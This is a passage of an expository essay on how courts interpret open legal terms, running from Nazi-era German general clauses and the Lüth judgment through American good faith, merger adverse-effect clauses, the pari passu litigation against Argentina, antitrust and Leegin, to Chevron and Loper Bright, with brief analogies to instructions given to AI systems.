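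West Germany kept the general clauses and interpreted them in light of its new constitution. In 1950 Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official, called for a boycott of a film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the antisemitic propaganda film *Jud Süß* under the Nazis. The film's producer and distributor sued under section 826 of the Civil Code, which makes people liable if they intentionally harm others in a way that offends good morals. A Hamburg court ordered Lüth to stop. On 15 January 1958 the Federal Constitutional Court overturned the order, because the Hamburg judges had given too little weight to freedom of speech when they decided what good morals required.

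The *Lüth* judgment made constitutional rights a guide to interpreting all the general clauses. It drew on the work of Günter Dürig, a constitutional lawyer who had called these clauses "breaching points" through which constitutional rights enter private law. Heinrich Lange, a Nazi law professor, had used the same image in 1933 to describe how Nazi ideas could enter the law, and Haferkamp thinks Dürig may not have noticed the resemblance. In both periods lawyers left the wording of the code unchanged and interpreted it using ideas from outside the code.

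The Nazi movement had offered a party programme and the will of one man. But the constitution was a public text that promised rights to everyone, and a person who lost in the ordinary courts could take the case to a separate court. The new arrangement still left much to interpretation, since "human dignity" is hardly more precise than "good morals".

### Did the open wording cause the perversion?

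Precise wording did not reliably protect people either. Courts found ways around narrow provisions when they wanted to.

| What the text provided | What the court decided | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| The code listed the obstacles to marriage, and Jewish descent was not one of them | In August 1935 a court in Königsberg refused to let a German woman marry a Jewish man, three weeks before a law banned such marriages | Anstötz |
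| A film contract lapsed if the director died or fell ill | In 1936 the Reichsgericht allowed the film company to withdraw because the director was Jewish | Tauchen |
| A person could set aside a promise obtained by deliberate deceit | In 1938 a court in Nuremberg released an SS man from a guarantee, partly because his Jewish creditor had used a German name | Tauchen |
| Creditors could not seize a debtor's radio | A court held that the exemption did not apply to Jews | Tauchen |

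A court in Düsseldorf stated the underlying principle openly, saying that every legal provision contained an unwritten reservation that it must never benefit Jews. No drafter can write a rule precise enough to constrain a judge who accepts that principle. The Hamburg court, too, could probably have reached its result in the coffee case without section 138. Anstötz points out that another Berlin court had already used the commercial code's specific ban on misleading business names against Jewish owners.

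A precise text could delay the loss of rights, however. In 1940 the Reich Labour Court considered a decree of November 1938 that excluded Jews from the economy. It held that neither the wording nor the purpose of the decree allowed an employer to cut the pension of a Jewish employee who had retired before the decree took effect. The court left room for a few exceptional cases, but Rüthers found that these increasingly became the norm.

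In his 1997 article, Haferkamp criticises histories that start from Nazi doctrine and look backwards for its roots. Lawyers in the 1920s were debating several ways to control judges' use of fairness, and that debate collapsed after 1933 under the pressure to conform. He also thinks that explanations based on philosophical influences underrate the lawyers' plain political aims. There is some support for tracing the disaster back to 1923, when the Reichsgericht showed how much a general clause could do, because the judges' letter put good faith above statute nine years before the Nazis came to power. But the judges of 1923 had used section 242 against the government's currency, while the courts that voided the adoption and the coffee contract were helping the government.

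The open wording made it easier to pervert the law but did not cause the perversion. Courts drew on quite different sources to interpret the code's general clauses in 1923, 1935 and 1958, though not always the same clause. Between those years, the main changes were in who held power over the judges and where judges had to look for the clauses' content. If the code had contained only precise rules, the regime would have needed more new statutes or more judges willing to contradict plain words. It could pass statutes easily, because the government had been able to legislate without parliament since March 1933.

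General clauses saved the Nazi regime time and made decisions like the one about Manasse's adoption look like ordinary law. They also made the change harder to see. The marriage law of September 1935 stated what it prohibited, but the wording of sections 138 and 242 was the same in the 1938 code as in the 1932 code.

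## Can contracting parties keep control of open terms?

We should expect contracting parties to do better than most drafters at keeping an open term close to their aims. There are usually only two of them, they are often still in business when a dispute arises, and they can word their next contract differently, much as an AI developer can revise a model's instructions. The drafters of the German Civil Code, by contrast, could do nothing about a court that invoked it in 1935.

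### Good faith in American contracts

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have enacted with variations, requires good faith in performing and enforcing any contract it covers. For decades it generally defined good faith as "honesty in fact", with a stricter definition for merchants who bought and sold goods. An early draft had applied commercial standards more widely, but the drafters narrowed their use after practising lawyers objected. Later drafters restored the standards, first for cheques in 1990 and then in the general definition in 2001. Good faith now means honesty plus "the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing", though some states kept the older wording.

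The new definition changed results. In 1999 Maine's highest court ruled against a credit union that had let a customer draw immediately on cheques he had obtained by fraud. Nobody doubted the credit union's honesty, but the jury found that it had not followed reasonable commercial standards, so it lost the protection that the law gives innocent holders of a cheque. The old definition, which required only honesty, would probably have saved it. Menlove's lawyers had wanted the same test for his haystack. Unlike the changes in German good faith, the change in this definition has a date and a published text.

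Even the longer definition leaves a judge with a lot to decide. Robert Summers, an American law professor, argued in 1968 that good faith has no general meaning and is an "excluder", a word we understand through what it rules out. The philosopher J.L. Austin had described "real" in a similar way, since a real duck may be one that is not a decoy, or not a toy. On Summers's view, a judge should ask which kind of bad faith is at issue. The American Law Institute largely adopted this approach in 1981. Its examples of bad faith include slacking off, evading the spirit of the bargain and abusing a power to specify terms, and it considered a complete list impossible.

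In 1980 Steven Burton proposed a test for bad faith that would help with cases not yet in the catalogue. He argued that people who sign a contract give up other opportunities, and that they act in bad faith if they use their discretion under the contract to take those opportunities back. A roofer who has agreed to work "when the weather allows" may stay at home in a storm. But if he blames a light drizzle so that he can do a better-paid job, he is taking back an opportunity he gave up when he signed.

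The two approaches can lead to different results when a bank stops lending. Irving Trust had agreed to lend K.M.C., a grocery wholesaler in Tennessee, up to $3.5 million, and it controlled the account that received K.M.C.'s income. In 1982 it refused without warning to advance $800,000 that was within the limit, and K.M.C. collapsed. A federal appeal court upheld a $7.5 million verdict, holding that good faith required notice. A follower of Summers can easily defend the ruling by adding "cutting off a dependent borrower without warning" to the list of bad-faith conduct. Under Burton's test, the result depends on why the bank refused. The bank acted in bad faith if it wanted to recapture the chance to lend the same money elsewhere at a higher rate, but not if it feared it wouldn't be repaid, because a lender with discretion over each advance has not given up the right to protect itself.

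In 1990 another federal appeals court ruled on a bank that had cut off credit to a shoe retailer. The court disagreed with K.M.C. to the extent that K.M.C. required more notice than the contract did, and held that firms may enforce their contracts "to the letter". A banker could not have told from the words "good faith" which court was right, but could have settled the question by adding a sentence about notice to the loan agreement.

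### England, Canada and an imported phrase

English judges have mostly avoided a general duty of good faith. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), Lord Ackner called a duty to negotiate in good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". The courts prefer to deal with particular kinds of unfairness. For example, when an advertising agency kept 47 photographic transparencies about two weeks too long and was billed £3,783.50, the Court of Appeal reduced the bill because the picture library had not drawn enough attention to such an unusual charge.

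A European directive of 1993 then required Britain to use good faith in judging unfair terms in consumer contracts. Gunther Teubner, a German legal sociologist, argued in *Legal Irritants* (1998) that British judges would give the phrase a different meaning from the German one. German courts had developed good faith in an economy where firms, banks and trade associations cooperate closely over long periods, whereas British firms deal with each other more at arm's length. Teubner expected the directive, which was meant to unify European law, to create new differences.

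The House of Lords interpreted "good faith" in 2001, in a case about interest on consumer loans. Lord Bingham described it as "fair and open dealing", with terms set out clearly and without hidden traps. His reading resembles the older English concern about the photographic bill, as Teubner would have predicted. But Lord Steyn, another judge in the case, rejected the view that good faith was only about procedure. A single ruling also cannot show that the structure of the economy was responsible. If Teubner is right, a judge can apply an imported term sincerely and still defeat the uniformity it was imported to achieve.

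Canada's Supreme Court moved towards good faith on its own initiative in *Bhasin v. Hrynew* (2014). Harish Bhasin sold education savings plans for a company that misled him about its intentions and then declined to renew his contract, as the contract allowed. The court recognised good faith as an organising principle of contract law and used it to create a new duty not to lie to the other side or knowingly mislead them about performance of the contract. The company could still end the relationship, provided it did not deceive him about it. In 2020 the court applied the duty to a property manager who had let a snow-clearing contractor keep believing his contract was safe. Canadian parties may adjust what honesty requires in their dealings, but they cannot exclude the duty altogether.

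### Limiting the court's choices

American parties face a similar limit. Under the Uniform Commercial Code they cannot disclaim good faith, but they can agree on standards for measuring it, unless those standards are manifestly unreasonable. A lender can, for example, define adequate notice as five days. Parties can also list exceptions to an open term, and merger lawyers now do a great deal of this work.

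Parties can also choose which court will interpret their contract. New York allows the parties to most contracts worth at least $1 million to use its courts if they have also chosen its law, even when neither they nor the deal has any connection with the state. A foreign government and its lenders can therefore rely on experienced commercial judges and a large body of precedent, but they cannot control who the judges will be in twenty years.

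Parties who agree to arbitration can choose the arbitrators themselves or leave the choice to their trade association. Lisa Bernstein, who studied the arbitration system of American grain traders in the 1990s, found that its arbitrators kept closely to the written contract and the association's trading rules. They relied on broad standards much less than the Uniform Commercial Code encourages judges to. When awards are private, however, other firms cannot learn from them, and no precedents develop to clarify the open term.

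### Material adverse effect

A company that agrees to buy another usually has to wait months for shareholders and regulators to approve the deal. Most large merger agreements let the buyer withdraw if the target suffers a *material adverse effect*, also called a material adverse change. Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, use Pfizer's $68 billion purchase of Wyeth as an example. The agreement covered anything "materially adverse to the financial condition, assets, liabilities, business or results of operations" of Wyeth, and gave no figure for how large the harm had to be.

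The clause's drafters could easily have named a figure. Share prices and earnings are public, and one buyer made its purchase of Goodman Global conditional on earnings of at least $255 million before interest, tax and similar items. The cost of drafting therefore does not explain why most parties stay vague. Choi and Triantis suggest that the cost of litigation may be useful to the parties, because the seller knows more about the state of its business than the buyer or the court does.

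Suppose a buyer walks away, and the seller would gain $100 million by winning in court. A seller whose business is sound would win 80 per cent of the time, and one whose business has collapsed would win 20 per cent. A lawsuit costs $30 million. The sound seller expects to gain $80 million − $30 million = $50 million, so it sues. The collapsed one expects to lose $10 million, so it doesn't. If litigation were free, both would sue. If the contract capped the seller's recovery at $30 million, neither would, because even the sound seller would expect to recover only $24 million, less than the lawsuit costs. These figures are invented, but they show why the argument depends on the ratio of legal costs to the amount at stake, which the parties can adjust through termination fees, limits on evidence or arbitration.

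This is a possible advantage of vagueness, but Choi and Triantis do not claim to have shown that merger lawyers have it in mind. Practitioners often want precise terms instead. After the attacks of September 2001 and again after the financial crisis of 2008, many predicted that numbers would replace the vague wording, but the wording survived both times.

Delaware's judges made the clause hard to use. In 2001 Tyson Foods tried to abandon its purchase of the meat company IBP, partly because IBP's quarterly earnings had fallen by 64 per cent from a year earlier. The court called this kind of fall a "short-term hiccup" and ordered Tyson to complete the deal. A buyer had to show damage to the target's long-term earning power. No buyer managed this in Delaware until 2018, when a judge released the German company Fresenius from a $4.75 billion contract to buy the drug maker Akorn, as Hwang (2022)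 recounts in *Collaborative Intent*. *Some Thoughts on Akorn v. Fresenius*, from Adams on Contract Drafting, cites the opinion's 246 pages as an illustration of why drafters should be vague only when they can't be specific.

The clause helped buyers negotiate even while they were losing in court. In 2007 the buyer of Accredited Home Lenders, a struggling mortgage lender, invoked it and settled for $11.75 a share, down from $15.10. Much of the clause's value thus depends on bargaining that sets no precedent.

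The IBP court also refused to read an unwritten exception for general economic downturns into the clause, and told parties to write one if they wanted it. By 2008, parties had written an exception for changes in the general economy into well over 90 per cent of the large agreements in one survey. But most of these exceptions don't cover changes that hurt the target "disproportionately", and drafters rarely say how disproportionate the harm must be. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Mythical Adverse Effect* (2023) reports that the average definition has nearly tripled in length in two decades, and argues that a standard clause would have served the parties as well without the long negotiations.

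### A clause that nobody could explain

Merger lawyers argue over every word of the adverse-effect clause, but lawyers for governments that borrow abroad copied the *pari passu* clause for decades without being able to say what it was for. *Pari passu* is Latin for "with equal step". A company's bond that ranks pari passu with its other unsecured debts gets an equal share if the company goes bankrupt. But no court can liquidate a country, so the clause's purpose in a government bond is unclear.

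In 1996 Peru agreed with many of its creditors to restructure its debts. Elliott Associates, a fund that had bought Peruvian debt at a steep discount, refused the terms. In 2000 it persuaded a court in Brussels, which heard only Elliott's side, that the pari passu clause entitled it to a proportionate share of whatever Peru paid the others. Peru settled to avoid defaulting on its restructured bonds. Most lawyers in the field thought the court had misread the clause, yet *Dysfunction in Contract Drafting* (2014) notes that in a large majority of later deals the parties did not try to rule out the court's reading.

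Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott investigated this inaction in *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*. Scott had earlier helped develop the theory that drafters balance the costs of writing a contract against the costs of litigating it. Under that theory, one would expect a quick repair. The project included interviews with over 200 lawyers in New York, London, Frankfurt and Paris. According to Jotwell, most could not coherently explain the clause's origin, purpose or meaning.

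The most senior lawyers, about two dozen men, tended to answer with stories about the clause's history. Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati (2010), in *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu*, checked these stories against contracts from almost 200 years. The favourite story was that the clause stopped governments from setting aside particular revenues for new lenders, as Greece did in 1914 with customs receipts from two ports. Another was that lawyers had accidentally copied it from company bonds in the late 1980s and 1990s, when governments returned to borrowing through bonds instead of bank loans. A third was that it dated from the age of gunboats, when foreign powers could force something like a bankruptcy on a state. None of these stories adequately explained where the clause came from or what it meant.

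Argentina's version had two sentences. The first required its bonds to rank "pari passu and without any preference among themselves". The second required its "payment obligations" on them to rank at least equally with its other unsecured foreign debt. Argentina defaulted in 2001, and in 2005 and 2010 it offered its creditors new bonds worth much less than the old ones. Most accepted, but NML Capital, an affiliate of Elliott, refused. Argentina paid the holders of the new bonds and paid NML nothing.

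A New York judge ruled for NML in December 2011, and the Second Circuit agreed in October 2012. It held that the first sentence barred Argentina from issuing debt with a higher legal rank, and that the second barred it from paying the new bonds without also paying the old ones. Whenever Argentina paid the new bondholders, it had to pay NML the same fraction of what it then owed NML. The new bondholders were due only an instalment of interest, but NML's entire claim had fallen due. If Argentina paid a $10 instalment in full, it also had to pay in full a $100 debt to a holdout, a creditor who had refused the deal. Jones Day's *In Brief* (2012) puts the amount Argentina therefore had to pay the holdouts in the case at $1.3 billion.

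Weidemaier (2013), in *Sovereign Debt after NML v. Argentina*, explains that the court's reading departed from about a century of custom, in which governments in trouble stopped paying, offered creditors less, and resumed payments only to those who accepted. Bondholder committees had negotiated many such deals without suggesting that they broke the contract. On the court's reading, Argentina had given up this practice with one sentence about "payment obligations". NML had a better argument on narrower grounds, because Argentina had passed a law forbidding officials to settle with the holdouts, which arguably lowered the legal rank of their bonds. But a promise about legal rank would not justify an order to make equal payments.

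The Second Circuit upheld the orders again in August 2013. Morgan Lewis' *Second Circuit Rules Against Argentina, Grants Stay for Certiorari Petition* (2013) reports that the court tied its ruling to Argentina's extraordinary conduct and particular clause. Argentina defaulted on the new bonds in 2014 rather than pay the holdouts. It settled in April 2016, and Elliott received around $2.4 billion, according to *Sovereign Debt Restructurings* (2017).

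### How slowly the contracts changed

The Second Circuit had pointed out that governments and lenders were free to write different clauses. In *Variation in Boilerplate*, Stephen Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017) tracked whether they did, classifying 691 bond offerings by 90 governments between June 2011 and December 2016. (Albert Choi, who wrote about mergers, is a different person.) All the bonds were under foreign law, since a government can rewrite bonds under its own law by passing a statute.

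| Wording of the clause | 2011 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds rank equally | 22.6% | 17.6% | 26.0% | 47.5% | 69.4% |
| Bonds rank equally in payment | 30.2% | 34.4% | 31.3% | 20.5% | 8.3% |
| Bonds must be paid equally | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Any of these, subject to mandatory local law | 47.2% | 47.3% | 41.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |

The wording closest to Argentina's, "rank equally in payment", was slightly more common in 2013 than before the first ruling. Only a handful of governments changed the core of the clause before October 2014. Some others kept the core unchanged and added a warning to investors or a statement that they did not understand it to require proportionate payments. *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2017) points out that governments in the meantime issued trillions of dollars in bonds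 with the uncorrected wording.

Lawyers gave several reasons for waiting. Nobody wanted to be first to depart from a standard form, and a higher court might still correct the mistake. The officials and bankers who issue a bond have usually left their jobs by the time the country defaults. A government that clarified its new bonds might suggest to a court that its old ones meant something else.

The change came after three meetings in October 2014, at Columbia Law School, the New York Federal Reserve and the annual gathering of the World Bank and International Monetary Fund (IMF). Two of the researchers had organised the Columbia meeting to find out why nothing was changing, and they acknowledge that the meeting may have contributed to the change. *Revising Boilerplate* (Choi, Scott and Gulati, 2019), a later study of company contracts, again found that lawyers widely revise a standard clause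 once an event leads them to expect that others will do the same.

Choi, Gulati and Scott call a term like pari passu a *black hole* because lawyers repeat it by rote until nobody remembers its purpose. No client cares about the wording, so junior drafters tinker with it and variations accumulate. A court that assumes every variation was deliberate then reads meaning into an added word such as "payment". Twelve governments whose wording the ruling did not affect still joined the move to the oldest and simplest version, dropping the exception for local law that had given them the best protection against holdouts. If the variations had been deliberate, these governments should have kept their wording.

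This is good evidence that governments were not strongly attached to their wording, but it does not prove that the wording had been meaningless. Most of the governments that revised their clauses also added a statement denying any duty to make proportionate payments, so those that dropped the local-law exception may have thought they no longer needed it. The IMF was also urging everyone to adopt the simple version. Marcel Kahan and Shmuel Leshem suggest instead that some governments accept a greater risk from holdouts to assure lenders that they will not default lightly. The contracts that Weidemaier and colleagues collected suggest that lawyers adapted their terms quite often, whatever they told interviewers about copying.

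The slow response is harder to dismiss. After the Peruvian case, the same market took about two and a half years to rewrite its pages of rules on how bondholders vote, but it left the few lines of the pari passu clause unchanged. Choi and colleagues think this is because lawyers understood the voting rules but had no agreed meaning for pari passu, so they could not easily correct a court's reading of it.

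In December 2016, after most new bonds had adopted the simple wording, the New York judge explained that his order against Argentina had always rested on both the wording and Argentina's treatment of its creditors and the court.

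## How have open terms in statutes changed meaning?

Parties who dislike how a court reads their contract can word the next one differently, but a statute usually stays in force until the legislature amends it, which may be long after everyone who voted for it has died. The US Congress passed the Sherman Act, its main law against cartels and monopolies, in 1890. Section 1 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", and Congress has never changed that phrase. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer broke this law by agreeing with its dealers on minimum resale prices, but in 2007 it held that such agreements may be lawful.

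### From every restraint to unreasonable restraints

Read literally, section 1 of the Sherman Act would outlaw most of commerce. A roofer who promises to spend Monday on one house restrains his own trade, because he can't work on another house that day. The Supreme Court nevertheless came close to a literal reading in 1897, when it held that railway companies could not agree on freight rates even if the rates were reasonable. Justice Edward White dissented. In 1911, as Chief Justice, he wrote for the Court in *Standard Oil Co. v. United States* that the act forbade only unreasonable restraints. The company still lost and had to break up. Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed with the result but accused his colleagues of adding a word that Congress had declined to add.

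Justice Anthony Kennedy describes the resulting *rule of reason* in the Supreme Court's *Leegin Creative Leather Products, Inc. v. PSKS, Inc.* (2007). A judge or jury weighs all the circumstances of a restraint, including its history, its effects and the market power of the businesses involved. Courts skip this inquiry for some practices, such as price fixing and market division among competitors, and treat them as illegal *per se*, or in themselves, whatever the competitors' reasons. These bans are rules that courts have made out of a standard, as Kaplow's account would lead us to expect. Kennedy says courts should create such a rule only after considerable experience with a practice.

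The ban on minimum resale prices came from *Dr. Miles Medical Co. v. John D. Park & Sons Co.* The Court decided the case six weeks before *Standard Oil*, when it had little experience with the subject. Dr. Miles made medicines and sold them only to distributors who agreed to resell them at set prices. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court held these agreements unlawful under both the common law and the Sherman Act. It relied on an old common-law rule against general limits on an owner's freedom to sell, and compared the scheme to a cartel among dealers.

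### The belt maker and the boutique

Leegin sold belts and other accessories under the brand name Brighton in more than 5,000 American shops, most of them small. It refused to supply shops that sold below its suggested prices. Kay's Kloset, a women's clothes shop in Lewisville, Texas, had once earned 40 to 50 per cent of its profits from Brighton. In December 2002 Leegin discovered that the shop was selling the whole line at 20 per cent off. When the shop refused to raise its prices, Leegin stopped supplying it, and the shop's owner sued. The trial judge refused to hear an economist's evidence that the policy helped competition, because under *Dr. Miles* that could make no difference. The jury awarded $1.2 million, which the judge tripled under antitrust law.

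The Supreme Court reversed the judgment five to four. Kennedy's main economic argument was that minimum prices can protect customer service. Suppose one shop pays trained staff to help customers choose a handbag, and a rival saves that money and charges less. Customers may take the advice in the first shop and buy in the second, until the first shop stops giving advice. A minimum price removes the reason to switch shops, which may help the brand compete with other brands. Kennedy accepted that manufacturers or retailers could also use minimum prices to run a cartel. Because the practice might help or harm consumers, he wanted courts to judge each case under the rule of reason.

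Kennedy still had to explain why the Court should overrule a 96-year-old decision. Judges are especially reluctant to change their reading of a statute, because the legislature can amend it. Kennedy answered that the Court had always treated the Sherman Act as a "common-law statute". "Restraint of trade" came from judge-made law, and its content was already changing when Congress passed the Act in 1890. On this view, Congress adopted both the term and the judges' way of developing it. Quoting an earlier case, Kennedy argued that it would make no sense for the rule of reason to evolve while the list of per se bans stayed fixed.

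The historical evidence for this view is mixed. Senator John Sherman told his colleagues that his bill applied old and well-recognised principles of the common law, which might mean he wanted courts to keep the principles of 1890. The practical argument is stronger. Nobody could enforce section 1 as written, and Congress did not list the forbidden practices, so the courts had to work out what they were.

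If Congress did leave this work to the courts, *Dr. Miles* and *Leegin* were both faithful to the method Congress assumed, and a decision to keep *Dr. Miles* would have been too.

Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote the dissent, found "no change in circumstances in the past several decades" that helped the majority. The majority's economic arguments had been familiar for about half a century, and Congress had heard them. From 1937 to 1975, federal law let each state decide whether to permit minimum resale prices. When Congress repealed this permission, the practice was lawful in 36 of the 50 states, and the Justice Department argued that it had raised prices by 19 to 27 per cent. Breyer concluded that Congress had deliberately extended the *Dr. Miles* ban to the whole country. In 1977 the Supreme Court had described the repeal as approval of the ban.

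Kennedy replied that the repeal only removed an exemption and returned the practice to the courts. Congress "could have set the *Dr. Miles* rule in stone", he wrote, but had chosen flexibility. Breyer has the better account of what members of Congress expected in 1975. But they enacted only the repeal, and a legislature that relies on a court's reading without enacting it risks the court changing that reading.

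New facts explain little of the change between 1911 and 2007. Shops had always been able to undercut rivals who offered better service. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had defended the ban before Congress in 1975, but by 2007 both wanted the Court to abandon it. Economists had meanwhile persuaded many lawyers to judge business practices by their economic effects, and many federal judges had attended courses in economics. The Court also had different members. We cannot tell from the opinions how the judges of 1911 would have responded to the newer economics.

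Breyer's other objection was about cost. He admitted that the question would have been difficult if the Court were starting afresh, but he doubted that judges and juries could reliably tell helpful agreements from harmful ones. *Dr. Miles* had given businesses a rule that was cheap to apply. *Leegin* undid that saving by turning the rule back into a standard, so manufacturers and shops must now argue about market power and hire economists.

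### What did Congress want in 1890?

Kennedy dismissed the older laws that protected small shops from discounters as "foreign to the Sherman Act", because they had nothing to do with competition and consumer welfare. The act does not mention consumer welfare. The phrase entered antitrust law largely through Robert Bork, a law professor and later a judge. He argued in 1966 that the debates in Congress showed that legislators meant courts to pursue only consumer welfare. Bork used the phrase to mean the wealth of society as a whole, so he counted companies' profits as well as customers' savings. In 1979 the Supreme Court cited his later book when it described the act as a "consumer welfare prescription".

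In 1982 another law professor, Robert Lande, read the same debates and argued instead that Congress mainly wanted to stop powerful companies from taking wealth from consumers through high prices. Legislators had denounced overcharging as robbery and extortion. Lande also argued that few of them could have had Bork's kind of efficiency in mind, because economists were only beginning to work out how a monopoly reduces a society's total wealth.

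The two aims lead to different results when a merger both raises prices and cuts costs. Suppose two companies together sell 100 machines at 10 each, which just covers their costs. After they merge, each machine costs 8 to make, but the price rises to 11 and sales fall to 90. The ten buyers who no longer buy valued a machine at between 10 and 11, so they lose 0.5 each on average.

| Effect of the merger | Customers | Companies | Society |
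|---|---|---|---|
| 90 machines sell for 1 more | −90 | +90 | 0 |
| 10 customers no longer buy | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| 90 machines cost 2 less to make | 0 | +180 | +180 |
| Total | −95 | +270 | +175 |

A court that followed Bork would allow this invented merger because society gains 175, while one that followed Lande would forbid it because customers lose 95. But if the companies had simply formed a cartel, with no cost savings, customers would lose 95, the companies would gain 90 and society would lose 5, so both courts would forbid it. The legislators of 1890 were mostly angry about arrangements like the cartel, so they could condemn them without deciding whether the loss to customers or the loss to society mattered.

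Lande has the stronger evidence about what angered the legislators, but Bork could point to Senator George Hoar's assurance that a man who won all the business through superior skill would not be a monopolist. A Congress that cared only about high prices might have objected, since he could charge high prices too. This suggests that the legislators valued efficiency to some extent, but not how far they would have let prices rise to get it. A better historian might find out which complaint they made more often, but the merger would still present Hart's problem, because the drafters never made their aim definite.

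Courts then interpreted Bork's phrase. In *Leegin*, Kennedy distinguished restraints that are "harmful to the consumer" from those in the consumer's interest. Read literally, this wording is closer to Lande's concern for consumers than to Bork's total welfare, although Kennedy cited Bork's book and reached a result that Bork had long favoured.

### References that move with the law

Whenever a statute borrows from another body of law, the same question arises as with "restraint of trade", where the argument was over whether the phrase brought in the common law of 1890 or a common law that would keep changing. A *static reference* adopts the other law as it stood at enactment, while a *dynamic reference* adopts it as it stands when a court applies the statute. In two cases decided six weeks apart in early 2019, the Supreme Court held that one old phrase kept its original content and that the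 content of another had changed.

The phrase "contracts of employment" kept its meaning. Dominic Oliveira drove lorries for New Prime under an agreement that called him an independent contractor and required all disputes to go to an arbitrator. He sued over his pay. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes courts enforce such agreements, but it exempts the "contracts of employment" of certain transport workers. New Prime argued that the exemption covered only employees, as a modern lawyer might assume.

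In the Supreme Court's *New Prime Inc. v. Oliveira* (2019), all eight participating justices ruled for the driver. Justice Neil Gorsuch looked at what "contract of employment" meant in 1925. Dictionaries of the time treated "employment" more or less as a synonym for work, and courts and legislatures often used the full phrase for agreements with independent contractors, such as lawyers. The exemption itself referred to "workers". Gorsuch reasoned that judges who gave old words new meanings would be amending statutes without going through Congress, and would disrupt people's reliance on the settled meaning. He allowed an exception for statutes that refer to an outside source of law and "fairly warn readers" that they must follow its later changes.

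A 1945 statute turned out to contain such a reference. It gives international organisations the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments, which hardly anyone could then sue in an American court. Foreign governments were doing more and more business, so in 1952 the State Department decided that they should no longer have immunity for their commercial dealings. Congress enacted a similar rule in 1976.

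The International Finance Corporation (IFC), a development bank with 184 member countries, lent $450 million in 2008 to help build a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local farmers and fishermen sued the bank in Washington, alleging that the plant had polluted their air, land and water. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court had to decide whether the IFC had the immunity that foreign governments had in 1945 or the narrower immunity they have today.

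Seven justices chose the immunity that governments have today. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that Congress could have written "absolute immunity" or named a date, as it had in other laws. By writing "same", it tied the organisations' immunity to that of governments. Roberts compared this wording to that of a civil rights law of 1866, which gives citizens of every race the "same right" as white citizens to enter into contracts. Lawyers take that law to guarantee continuing equality, whatever rights white citizens have at the time. He also relied on the *reference canon*, a rule of interpretation well established by 1945. If a statute refers to a general subject, such as the immunity of governments, courts apply the law on that subject as it now stands. If it cites another statute by title or section number, they apply the cited text as it stood when the citing statute was enacted.

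These two cases differ in whether the words have meaning on their own. A reader in 1925 could tell what a contract to do work was without consulting any particular body of law, but a reader of the immunity statute had to look up the current rules to learn what immunity foreign governments enjoyed. The IFC argued that Congress had used a common-law term with a settled meaning, like "fraud", but Roberts answered that this immunity was not such a term.

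"Restraint of trade" is harder to classify. It was a common-law term, like "fraud", and courts ordinarily presume that Congress adopts the settled meaning of such terms. The Court avoids fixing the term's meaning as of 1890 by finding that everyone at the time knew its content was changing. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with Gorsuch about the truck driver, but wrote separately to cite the Sherman Act as an example of a law that Congress designed for changing circumstances.

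Breyer, the only dissenter in *Jam*, thought the word "same" could not settle the question, because it could mean the same as in 1945 or the same as now. So he looked at what Congress wanted at the end of the Second World War, which was to keep American promises to new bodies such as the United Nations and to make it easier for them to work in the United States. Much of that work was commercial in form. The relief agency that shipped food and clothing to war survivors had to spend about 67 per cent of its budget on American goods and services. An immunity that excluded commercial dealings would have given such an agency little protection.

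Roberts replied that the 1945 statute set only a default level of immunity, and that an organisation's founding charter could grant more. Breyer answered that American courts could not apply many of these charters without further legislation. The United Nations depended on the 1945 statute for its immunity from commercial lawsuits until 1970. Breyer is probably right about the results Congress expected, though the majority's reading of the statute's words is more natural. Drafters who choose a dynamic reference may therefore lose an outcome they wanted, even if every later court reads the reference correctly.

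An AI developer who tells a system to follow "the law on privacy" must also choose between a static and a dynamic reference. With a static reference, the system may keep applying rules that the legislature has repealed. With a dynamic one, anyone who can change privacy law can also change what the system does. In *Jam*, the content of the 1945 statute first changed because of a State Department letter, seven years after Congress passed it.

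### Who fills the gap?

American agencies apply most federal statutes before any court does, and for forty years they often had the final say on what an unclear statute meant. In *Chevron* (1984), the Supreme Court considered whether a "stationary source" of air pollution had to be a single device or could be a whole plant. The Environmental Protection Agency had let states treat a plant as a single source. The Court accepted this and told judges to defer to any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute. An agency under a new president could then adopt a different reasonable reading.

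In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court (2024) overruled *Chevron*. It relied on a 1946 statute that requires courts reviewing an agency's action to "decide all relevant questions of law". Judges may still learn from an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the statute at issue and has kept it since, but they must reach their own conclusion. An agency that changes its reading with each election now has less influence over a court.

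After *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency the job of defining a term, or tell it to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court must then fix the limits of the agency's authority and check that it has reasoned properly within them. For example, if a statute covers "ladders", a court decides whether a step stool is one, but if the statute tells an agency to require "reasonable" precautions on ladders, the agency chooses the precautions. The statute behind OSHA's ladder regulation gives the agency this kind of choice, since it authorises standards that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe employment. A vague word such as "reasonable" can therefore leave an agency more freedom than an ambiguous technical term.

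It is not always clear whether a statutory term leaves a judgment to an agency or has a meaning for courts to decide. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a dispute over a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court considered a law that requires a "detailed" statement of a project's environmental effects. It held that judges should largely let the agency decide how much detail is enough. The Court could also have treated the meaning of "detailed" as a question of law for judges. In *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, an article on an advocacy group's website, Mulvey and Pepson (2026) list how courts should police such delegations among the questions that *Loper Bright* left unresolved. They also ask how much weight "due respect" for an agency's view requires, and which decisions from the *Chevron* years still bind.

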